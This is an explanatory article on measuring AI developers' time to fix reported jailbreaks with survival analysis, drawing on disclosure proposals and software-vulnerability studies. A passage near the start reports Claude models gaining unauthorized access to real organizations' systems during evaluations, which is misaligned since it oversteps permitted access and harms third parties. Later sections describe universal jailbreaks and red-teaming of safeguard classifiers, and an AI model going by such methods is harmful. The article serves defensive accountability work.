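# Measuring how fast AI developers fix reported model failures with survival analysis

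## Failure reports, fixes and the basic statistics of waiting times

Survival analysis is a branch of statistics that studies how long it takes until something happens. Medical researchers use it to follow patients until death, relapse or recovery, and software researchers use it to measure how long security bugs last. People keep finding ways to make AI models do things they should not do, and many report these failures to the developer. Survival analysis could estimate what share of the reported failures is still unfixed after 30 or 90 days. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an analysis for an AI developer. Deciding what to count as a failure, a report and a fix takes more work than the mathematics, which dates from 1958 and fits on one line.

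### What counts as a failure

A model failure is behavior by a deployed AI system that breaks its developer's stated or implied policy. The best-known kind involves a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A model can also fail during an ordinary task, without anyone trying to get past its safeguards.

This definition is close to that of a *flaw* in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is its broadest term. An *incident* is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper defines *hazard* and *vulnerability* identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term and security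 professionals the second.

A customer-service chatbot that strangers can talk into giving out other customers' addresses has a flaw from the day it launches. A security team would call the flaw a vulnerability, and a safety engineer would call it a hazard. An incident occurs when the chatbot gives out someone's address. The broad term "flaw" is more useful for measuring fix times because a developer should repair the weakness whether or not it has harmed anyone yet.

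Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw slightly differently, as any unexpected behavior outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. They want developers to write down intent and scope in advance so that complaints can be judged against them. They also point out that everybody expects machine-learning systems to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is therefore of little use to its maker, while a report that describes an easy way to evade the filter is valuable. A single output can be bad enough to count as a failure, but often it depends on how frequently the bad output occurs. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, accordingly recommend that a report on a model's outputs include how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

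Models can misbehave seriously without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies of the models: motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents happened during an evaluation, so they fall outside a definition limited to deployed systems, though the tendencies may fall within it. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, so it is hard to say when the waiting time for a fix should start.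 Candidates include the date of the incident report and the date of the first system card to mention the problem.

### One report, from discovery to publication

The start of the waiting time is clearer for an outside report, because someone sends it to the developer on a particular day. Longpre and Appel propose a report template with fields for the system concerned, timestamps, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, the policies it violates and tags to help the developer set priorities.

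A case from June 2026 went through all the usual stages and also involved the US government. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, and according to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials and then spoke to the treasury secretary. The next day, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

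The next step was triage, in which a developer reproduces the problem and decides how much it matters. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It judged the jailbreak minor because the behavior lay in what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its safeguards block out of caution. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen the Amazon report. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she argued that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the model had done what it was meant to do. On that view there was no failure, but by Anthropic's own account the safeguards should have blocked the behavior and did not, which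 is enough to break a stated policy.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for such decisions, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. This matters for measuring delays because a report can become less severe while it waits, even if the developer changes nothing.

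Developers reject some reports at triage. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed a different jailbreak of Fable 5, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A rejection like this is a competing event, an outcome that ends the wait without a fix.

Anthropic fixed the failure in the Amazon report with an improved safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company published its account on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls. A second Fortune article (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision, and users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

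Anthropic's account gives no date for Amazon's report, which apparently arrived between June 9 and June 11. On those dates, the fix took at most three days if shutting off the model counts, or 20 to 22 days if the problem was fixed only when the new classifier reached users.

### Kinds of repair

A fix is a change after which a reported failure no longer occurs above a stated rate. Developers can fix a failure in several ways, some much quicker than others.

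Training a new classifier is an attractive response to a jailbreak because it leaves the main model unchanged. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed classifier, built on a small 1.7-billion-parameter language model, that went through six rounds of updates. The updates responded to confirmed failures, either new forms of jailbreak or harmful subjects that the classifier did not yet cover. The drawback of such repairs is false alarms. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often than the old one during routine coding and debugging.

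A developer can also retrain the model itself so that it declines the request without a classifier. Cattell and colleagues list retraining, changing the architecture and even redefining the system's purpose as possible remedies for machine-learning problems, and contrast them with the clear repair steps for ordinary software bugs. Retraining is slower than adding a classifier, and the developer has to test the model again afterwards because training away one behavior can disrupt others.

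The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Editing it can take minutes, and the edit applies immediately to everyone using that product. But it is a weak fix, because the model may not follow the new instruction, and business customers who build on the model often write their own system prompts.

Product changes alter the system around the model. Cattell and colleagues mention ProofPudding, the first problem caused by a machine-learning model to be entered in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An email security system's scores could help an attacker build a working copy of its filter, and the mitigation was to limit the information the system gave out.

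The bluntest fix is to withdraw access, as Anthropic did under government orders on June 12. This stops the failure immediately, but it also stops every legitimate use.

A single report can lead to more than one of these fixes. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it had a range of rapid responses to jailbreaks "with different tradeoffs", and in 2026 it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed the severity. A quick stopgap and a lasting repair will then have different dates. A record of fix times should state the kind of repair. Otherwise, a developer that mostly edits system prompts will look better than one that retrains its models.

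### Waiting times without an ending

A developer's list of failure reports, with the date each one arrived and the date of any fix, is an example of what statisticians call time-to-event data. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, explains why ordinary averages suit such data badly. Waiting times are skewed, with many early events and a few very late ones, and some patients have not had the event when the study ends.

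The term for this missing ending is right-censoring. In the case of AI, the failure was still unfixed at the last observation, and all anyone knows about its time to fix is that it is longer than that. Perhaps the study closed while the report was open, or perhaps a researcher who had been retesting the jailbreak stopped doing so. (Someone who retests only now and then may also find that the fix happened at an unknown point between two checks, which is interval censoring.)

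Clark and colleagues use a lung cancer trial to show what researchers miss when they ignore time. In the trial, 81% of patients who received radiotherapy alone relapsed, against 69% of those who also received chemotherapy. These percentages don't include how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments. Similarly, two developers could each fix 80% of their reports, one within a week and the other within half a year.

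The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies it to software, as the probability that a vulnerability is still unresolved. The survival curve plots S(t) against time, starting at 1 and never rising. For AI failures, S(30) and S(90) are the shares still unfixed after 30 and 90 days. A steep fall is good here because it means failures are fixed quickly, whereas in a cancer study a slow fall is better.

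The hazard is the rate at which the developer is fixing the failures still open at a given time. If a developer fixes 2% of its open failures every day, 55% remain after 30 days and 16% after 90 days, and the median time to fix is 35 days. If the rate instead drops to 0.5% a day after the first 30 days, perhaps because only the hard cases are left, the 30-day figure is the same, but 40% of the failures are still open after 90 days. The whole survival curve can be calculated from the whole hazard, and vice versa, but the hazard is harder to estimate from real data, and the estimates tend to be noisy.

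### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The standard way to compute a survival curve from incomplete records is the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n), taken over all fix times up to t

Here d is the number of failures fixed at that time, and n is the number still open and under observation just before it. Each factor is the share of open failures that remain open past one fix date. Multiplying the factors gives the share that remain open past all of those dates.

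In an example with six reports, the developer fixed three of them, 5, 12 and 30 days after they arrived. The other three were still open when last observed, one at 10 days after arrival and two at 40 days.

| Day | What happened | Open just before (n) | Fixed (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One fix | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | One open report drops out of sight | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
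| 12 | One fix | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.63 |
| 30 | One fix | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.42 |
| 40 | Observation of two open reports ends | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |

The curve does not change when a report drops out on day 10. That report counts among the six on day 5 because it was known to be open then, but not among the four on day 12 because its status was unknown by that point.

The estimated share still unfixed after 30 days is 42%. There is no estimate for 90 days because nobody followed any of these reports past day 40. The median is the time at which the curve first drops to 0.5. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, uses this rule. Here the curve passes 0.5 on day 30, so the median time to fix is 30 days. If a curve never drops to 0.5, we know only that the median is longer than the follow-up. Six reports are far too few for a real judgment, and the usual 95%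 confidence interval around the 42% runs from about zero to 85%.

Software researchers already use this formula on fix times. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, apply it to the Linux operating system, using a dataset of 6,464 vulnerabilities. For each case they record the date of the fix or the end of the study, whichever is earlier, and a marker that is 1 if there was a fix and 0 if there was not. A developer's list of AI failures would need the same two entries. The Linux waiting times, however, start when a programmer introduced the bug, which may be years before anyone noticed it, so they can't be used to judge how quickly a company responds to a report.

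### Why the open reports have to stay in

Leaving out the open reports and publishing the median of the fixed ones would be easier but misleading. In the example, the fixed reports took 5, 12 and 30 days, so the median would be 12 days. The developer would look more than twice as fast as the curve shows, and every failure would appear to be fixed within a month.

This happens because the fixed reports at any moment are mostly the ones that were quick to fix, while the slow ones are still open. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which fixes 2% of its open failures a day, receives 100 reports at once. The median time to fix among the fixed reports is 5 days when measured after 10 days, and 13 days when measured after 30. The true median is 35 days. The shorter the period of data, the more this method underestimates the median, which is a problem in a field where companies replace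 their models every few months.

The median of fixed reports can also make a developer look slower for fixing more failures. Suppose the developer in the six-report example had also fixed one of the last two failures on day 40. The median of its fixed reports would have risen from 12 days to 21. The Kaplan-Meier median would have stayed at 30 days, and the curve would have dropped to 0.21.

A study can also drop open cases by accident. Przymus and colleagues write that they treat vulnerabilities with no fix by the end of the study as right-censored, but also that they exclude cases without a timestamp for the fix. If that exclusion covers vulnerabilities that had no fix yet, it removes the cases that censoring is meant to keep, and the paper's survival curves fall too fast.

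### What the estimator assumes about lost reports

The Kaplan-Meier estimator requires censoring to be independent. According to Clark and colleagues, patients who drop out of a study should be as likely to have the event later as those who remain. Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas (2021), in *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, add that the comparison is between patients with similar characteristics. For AI failures, this would mean comparing jailbreaks with other jailbreaks, for example, and severe failures with other severe failures.

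In the six-report example, the assumption matters for the report that could no longer be tracked after day 10. Four others were still open then, and the developer had fixed two of them by day 30. The estimator in effect gives the lost report a 50% chance of having been fixed by day 30.

Censoring reports that are open only because the study has ended is usually harmless, since the end date is unrelated to how quickly they get fixed. It can still mislead if the developer is getting faster or slower over time, because the newest reports have the shortest follow-up. Reports that drop out during the study are more likely to bias the results. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because the drug is making them ill or their condition is getting worse. Similarly, a researcher might give up on a report because the developer no longer answers. Such a failure will probably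 stay open longer than most, so censoring it makes the developer look faster than it is. But another researcher may stop checking because the jailbreak seems to have stopped working, and censoring that report makes the developer look slower than it is.

An analyst cannot tell from the records which of these happened, because they don't cover what came next. If only a few reports go missing, the error is small. Otherwise the analyst can compute the curve twice, first assuming the developer fixed every lost report the day after it disappeared, then assuming it never fixed any of them. For the six reports, the first assumption leaves 33% unfixed after 30 days and gives a median of 12 days, while the second gives 50% and 30 days. The whole difference comes from one report that nobody followed up.

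## The case for publishing how long AI fixes take

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls for an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports that would publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and so has Gleave's team at FAR.AI, so both men know the reporting process from the researcher's side.

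### Why the waiting time matters

Anyone who knows a working jailbreak can keep using it until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. They also argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If so, the time to fix measures the part of the danger that the developer controls. A company can't respond to a jailbreak it has never heard of, but after the report arrives, the length of the wait is partly its own choice. (How dangerous the wait is depends on whether anyone else has found the same jailbreak.)

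According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google considers disclosure programs the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. The Fable 5 case fits their view, since Anthropic had a new classifier in use about three weeks after Amazon's report. But that jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic had two models offline and a strong reason to hurry. Published fix times would help settle this. If several developers regularly fixed universal jailbreaks within weeks, Google's explanation would be hard to believe.

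Developers decide for themselves how serious a report is, often using criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks as an exception. They think developers are tempted to underrate reports because companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave has personal contacts at many of these companies, but he finds that the companies still dispute the severity of his team's findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

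Letting developers grade the severity of the reports they receive could also distort published fix times. Suppose two developers receive the same ten reports and work at the same speed, fixing four in 10 days and the other six in 60 days. The first developer counts all ten and publishes a median of 60 days. The second classes the six slow ones as not serious, excludes them, and publishes a median of 10 days for "serious jailbreaks". A fair comparison needs someone else to grade the reports, or at least a rule that every report counts.

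Outsiders currently can't tell which developers fix reported failures quickly. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, which doesn't show whether anyone read the email or fixed the problem. Users who press Google's "thumbs-down" button get no confirmation that anyone has received their complaint, and they can't follow what happens to it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreak reports, but under confidentiality agreements. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes jailbreaking as hard to track from outside, with information scattered across system cards, academic papers and Twitter posts.

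As a result, a developer gets little credit for responding within days and loses little by ignoring reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to have comparable figures for all developers, and say a clearinghouse would also give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines. Their case for measurement doesn't depend on those deadlines, because a business choosing between two models would want to know how quickly each developer repairs its safeguards.

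### Who would keep the records

The proposed clearinghouse would accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked. It would grade each report on a standard scale, with help from outside specialists, and notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before publication. Afterwards, the researcher could publish the work and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also add the case to its statistics. The precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports and fixes of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

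In their summary of a 34-author paper, Longpre and Appel propose a similar body called a Disclosure Coordination Center. Their main concern is that a flaw in one AI system often exists in others, but the researcher who finds it may tell only one company. The center would pass the report on to everyone affected, set a publication date and handle requests for more time. Longpre and Appel don't ask it to rank developers by speed, but to handle those requests, its staff would need to know when each report arrived and whether the developer had fixed the flaw. Those records would supply most of the data needed for a survival analysis.

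Sending the same report to several developers would also make the comparison fairer. A developer that receives mostly difficult reports will look slow next to one that receives easy ones. If four developers receive the same jailbreak on the same day, the start date is identical and the problem is at least similar, so differences in the time to fix are due more to the developers themselves.

Part of this system already exists. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organizations could spend a day or more filling out their forms. The FLARE-AI tool replaces those forms with a single form with six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it.

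Anthropic keeps a public record of fixes to other people's software. Its models search open-source programs for vulnerabilities, and the company reports confirmed ones to the volunteers and companies that maintain the code. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that from January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious vulnerabilities. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a date and a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from the report. The hash doesn't reveal the report's contents, but once the report is public, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has changed the text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that if the company publishes a wrong patch date, the date stays visible as a correction. A clearinghouse could use the same method to show that it had received a jailbreak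 on a certain day without revealing how the jailbreak works.

This record also shows why counts alone are a poor substitute for waiting times. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. That percentage combines reports that were many months old with reports only a few days old. An older version of the page, quoted in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), gave 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, 61% of them would still have been open in November, more than five months later. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Comparing the two snapshots still reveals more about speed than the 12% figure does, and a complete list of report and patch dates would reveal much more.

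### Five answers from ordinary software

Researchers have measured fix times in ordinary software for years, but their results differ enormously, mostly because the teams chose to measure different things. *The Secret Life of CVEs*, first published in 2023, reports a median of 34 days. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 52 days. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter, 2026) reports a median of 1,335 days for all vulnerabilities and 1,668 for critical ones. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) reports an average of about 1,700 days for Java packages, and the Linux study by Przymus and colleagues reports a median of 1,976 days, or more than five years.

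| Study | Cases | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Life of CVEs* | 62,800 pairs of a project and a vulnerability | First public mention of the vulnerability | The project's last code change that mentions it | Median 34 days |
| Huang and colleagues | 131 vulnerabilities in five programs | Disclosure | Release of the patch | Mean 52 days |
| Sinterhauf and colleagues | 245,456 vulnerabilities | Publication | Last edit to the database entry | Median 1,335 days |
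| Ul Haq and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in 1,411 Java packages | First release with the bug | First later release without it | Mean about 1,700 days |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 Linux vulnerabilities | Code change that introduced the bug | First fix in each supported version | Median 1,976 days |

#### Where the clock starts

The Linux study counts from when a bug enters the code, so its figure measures how long users were exposed rather than how fast developers reacted. The figure can therefore be high even when developers react quickly. Przymus and colleagues also write that once Linux developers confirm a security vulnerability, they typically write, review and merge a patch within hours or days.

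The start date also affects what the study can show about severity. The Linux researchers found almost no association between severity scores and the speed of fixes. Critical vulnerabilities had a longer median time (2,115 days) than low-severity ones (1,562 days). For most of that time nobody knew about the bug and so nobody could have given it priority, which means the result doesn't show that Linux developers ignore severity when a report comes in. The scores are also poorly suited to testing this, since an outside database gives most Linux vulnerabilities nearly identical ratings. *The Secret Life of CVEs*, which measures from the date a vulnerability becomes public, found that projects fixed critical ones sooner, though this effect was also very weak.

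The age of the Linux version mattered more. The median wait rose steadily from 1,112 days in the newest version studied to 2,677 in the oldest. Przymus and colleagues call the effect modest. They measure it with Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no association. Its value here is 0.13, so someone who guessed that the fix in the newer version had the shorter wait would be right about 57% of the time.

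Some of this effect probably also comes from the start date. The oldest version, 5.4, dates from 2019, and most of its bugs entered the code before then. The newest, 6.12, came out in 2024 and also contains recent bugs. Even if the developers fixed both versions on the same day, the average bug in the older version would have existed longer.

The Java study has the same kind of start date, and its average has the further problem that slow patches dominate it. Ul Haq and colleagues report that most patches arrived within about 150 days, but the average was around 1,700. For both to be true, the slower patches must have taken around nine years on average.

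#### Where the clock stops

Sinterhauf and colleagues measure from the date of publication, which is reasonable for a study of how developers respond. Their weak point is the end date. The vulnerability database they used doesn't record when a patch appeared, so they used the date when someone last modified the entry. People edit entries for many other reasons, and even entries without a patch have a last-modified date.

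Two of the paper's own case histories conflict with the idea that a critical vulnerability typically waits four and a half years for a patch. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released patches for the Heartbleed bug within two days, and Microsoft patched the EternalBlue vulnerability before its disclosure. Critical vulnerabilities may have the longer median only because people keep updating the entries of well-known bugs.

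A mass update to the database may have inflated the figures further. On April 2, 2025, NIST, the US agency that runs the database, announced a new "deferred" label for old entries (NIST, 2026). A researcher quoted by SC Media estimated that the change could affect more than 94,000 vulnerabilities from before 2018. Sinterhauf and colleagues downloaded their data eight weeks after the announcement. If the new label counted as a modification, a bug patched within a week in 2012 would appear to have gone unfixed until 2025. The 1,335-day figure is best read as reflecting database maintenance, and it doesn't contradict the 34-day figure.

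#### Which cases are missing

*The Secret Life of CVEs* is the closest of the large studies to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for AI. The researchers searched 173 million code repositories for changes whose descriptions mention a CVE number. They treated each vulnerability in each project as a separate case, because one bug can require repairs in many projects. Half of the cases ended within 34 days, and a vulnerability had a 20% chance of remaining unfixed after 150 days.

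However, the researchers kept only fixes made within 365 days, to reduce noise in the data. This limit cut the collection from 97,700 cases to 62,800, a reduction of more than a third. It removed the cases that took longest, which lowers the median.

The published numbers allow a rough correction. Suppose all 34,900 missing cases took more than a year. Half of the full collection is 48,850 cases, which equals 78% of the cases the researchers kept. Since 80% of the kept cases were over by day 150, the median for the full collection would be just under 150 days, more than four times the published figure. About 49% of all cases, instead of 20%, would still have been open after 150 days. The researchers could have avoided the problem by treating the slow cases as right-censored at day 365.

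The corrected figure may be too high, because it measures the time until the *last* code change that mentions the vulnerability. A project that fixed a bug in a week and mentioned it again two years later would be recorded as taking more than two years. The true median for these projects is probably between 34 and 150 days. That range excludes projects that never fixed the vulnerability, as well as silent fixes, which don't mention the CVE number.

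Huang and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by checking each case by hand. In their sample, developers patched 43% of vulnerabilities within a week of disclosure and 67% within 30 days, so the median time to patch was between one week and 30 days. They too included only vulnerabilities that had a patch, but their small sample let them examine the delays more closely. They found detailed bug reports for 21 vulnerabilities, nine of which took between two and six attempts to patch. In one case, the last attempt came 96 days after the first. Measuring only the time to the first attempt would have understated that developer's fix time by about three months.

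### What carries over to AI models

The software studies are more useful for their methods than for their fix times. A clearinghouse could avoid the biggest errors by starting the clock when the developer receives the report, stopping it when a test shows that the failure is fixed, and keeping every report in the data. The studies don't provide a target for AI developers. We can't call 34 days a normal time to fix a jailbreak, partly because it isn't clear that 34 days is normal for a software bug.

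With those rules, the clearinghouse could also answer the severity question that the Linux study couldn't. If it graded each jailbreak on arrival, separate survival curves for severe and minor ones would show whether a developer deals with the most dangerous reports first. The software results suggest that the developer's circumstances matter too. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, the median was 25 days for more active projects and 64 for less active ones, a larger difference than the study found for most properties of the bugs. An AI developer might similarly neglect an older model it still offers customers.

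When a software company releases a patch, its customers still have to install it. After Heartbleed, affected companies took more than six months on average to do so, according to Sinterhauf and colleagues. Many AI models, by contrast, run on the developer's own servers, so a new safeguard classifier can protect all users on the day the developer switches it on. For these models, the time to fix is also the time until users are safe from the reported failure. This isn't true of models that people download and run themselves, since the developer can't make anyone replace an old copy.

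Evidence of the fix is harder to get. Open-source programmers publish dated records of their changes, so researchers could calculate thousands of fix times without asking permission. AI developers can change a classifier or a system prompt without telling the public. An outside study would need either dates from the developers or repeated tests of whether each jailbreak still worked.

The comparison with software also works better for some failures than for others. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers problems the organization finds while evaluating AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. Security vulnerabilities include universal jailbreaks and must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Most problems with a model's behavior fall into the second category, including patterns that make the model less reliable or harm its users' wellbeing.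 The case for publishing fix times is strongest for universal jailbreaks, because people broadly agree that the developer should fix them and can test whether it has.

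## The case against a single repair clock for AI failures

A developer that publishes one figure, such as a median of 20 days from report to fix, treats every jailbreak as a separate problem with a clear end and gives a trivial jailbreak the same weight as a dangerous one. These simplifications work reasonably well for software bugs, but there are serious arguments against applying them to AI models.

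### Why blocking a prompt may fix very little

An ordinary bug usually sits in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines removes it from every copy that includes the correction. A language model has no such lines. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes refusal as a boundary that the model approximates from its training data. Better data improve the approximation, but no model gets the boundary right everywhere. A jailbreak finds a place where it is wrong, and blocking that place leaves the others open. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

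In the worst case, a developer can fix every reported failure quickly and still leave attackers with a working jailbreak most of the time. Suppose a developer blocks each reported prompt after two days, and an attacker needs one day to find a variant that works. The developer can truthfully publish a median time to fix of two days, while the attacker has a working jailbreak two days out of every three. If the developer cut its time to fix to one day, the attacker would still have a working jailbreak half the time.

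Google gives a similar reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote the company as saying that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Google also argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That matters because security teams normally protect users from one another. Google's argument about sessions is weak for the jailbreaks that worry people most, since a weapon built with a model's help can harm people who don't use the model.

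Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no channel for reporting security problems at 96 of them, or 36%. Only 48 companies mentioned AI problems in their policies, and only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. By contrast, all nine that mentioned unauthorized access to data, a failure that resembles an ordinary security bug, accepted such reports. A company that turns away jailbreak reports has no report-to-fix times to publish, so a ranking by repair speed would cover only a few developers, probably the more conscientious ones.

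The study only weakly supports the idea that companies exclude these problems because nobody can repair them. The most common reason for excluding AI problems of any kind was a lack of demonstrated impact, which eight companies cited. Seven called the behavior normal for such a model, and five said that it was hard to reproduce. Only two said that they couldn't patch it, and one of them, OpenAI, still pays for some jailbreak reports. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% include a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that don't. A response need not be a repair, but the companies with timelines at least accept that they should respond to a report within a set time.

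### Measuring the hours to the next jailbreak

If new variants keep appearing, it may be more useful to measure how hard they are to find. Developers do this by red-teaming, which means asking skilled people to attack a system and recording how much work they need. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get forbidden answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

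Expert hours directly measure the effort an attack takes, and a developer gets no credit for blocking prompts one at a time. They also cover weaknesses that nobody has reported yet. But hours of effort are waiting times too, and it's easy to make the mistake of averaging only the completed ones. The average of 50 hours covers only the four people who succeeded. The other 335 stopped before they had a universal jailbreak, so their times are right-censored, and an estimate that included them would probably be higher.

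*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,736 hours of red-teaming on a newer Anthropic system. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that extracts at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on more than five of eight questions. The successful attack took 30 hours to discover, but "one vulnerability in 1,736 hours" describes the safeguards better because it includes the effort that failed.

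A single finding is also weak evidence of progress. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers, and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. At the old rate, they would have expected to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The true figure is probably higher, because attempts by the same person are not independent.

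The result also depends on the testers and their incentives. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the study of an earlier version, testers were paid as soon as they got answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody in their bounty program found a jailbreak that got an intermediate version of the system to answer every question. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

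New attack methods can make old results obsolete. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two companies use different safeguards, so the GPT-5.5 result doesn't show that Anthropic's had become weaker. But it does mean that a figure in expert hours needs a date and some description of the methods available to testers.

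Expert hours and fix times work best together, because the public's main concern is how much of the time an attacker can get hold of a working jailbreak. If new jailbreaks appear at random, one every G days on average, and each works for F days on average, the share of time with at least one working jailbreak is:

1 − e^(−F/G)

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days on average and is fixed after 5, a jailbreak is available about 15% of the time. Halving the time to fix reduces this to 8%, and so does making jailbreaks half as frequent. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available one day out of every five to ten, or less. If each lasted five days, that would allow a new one every 22 to 47 days on average.

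A record of fix times would help to estimate F, but the formula uses the average rather than the median, so a few very slow repairs can raise the estimate a lot. G depends on how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak and how many people are looking, and developers can only guess how many people that is.

### Blocking a whole class of attacks

A developer can block many variants of a jailbreak at once. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write imitations of an observed jailbreak for many different harmful requests, then trained a classifier on them. With one observed example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, the best classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of modified versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15.

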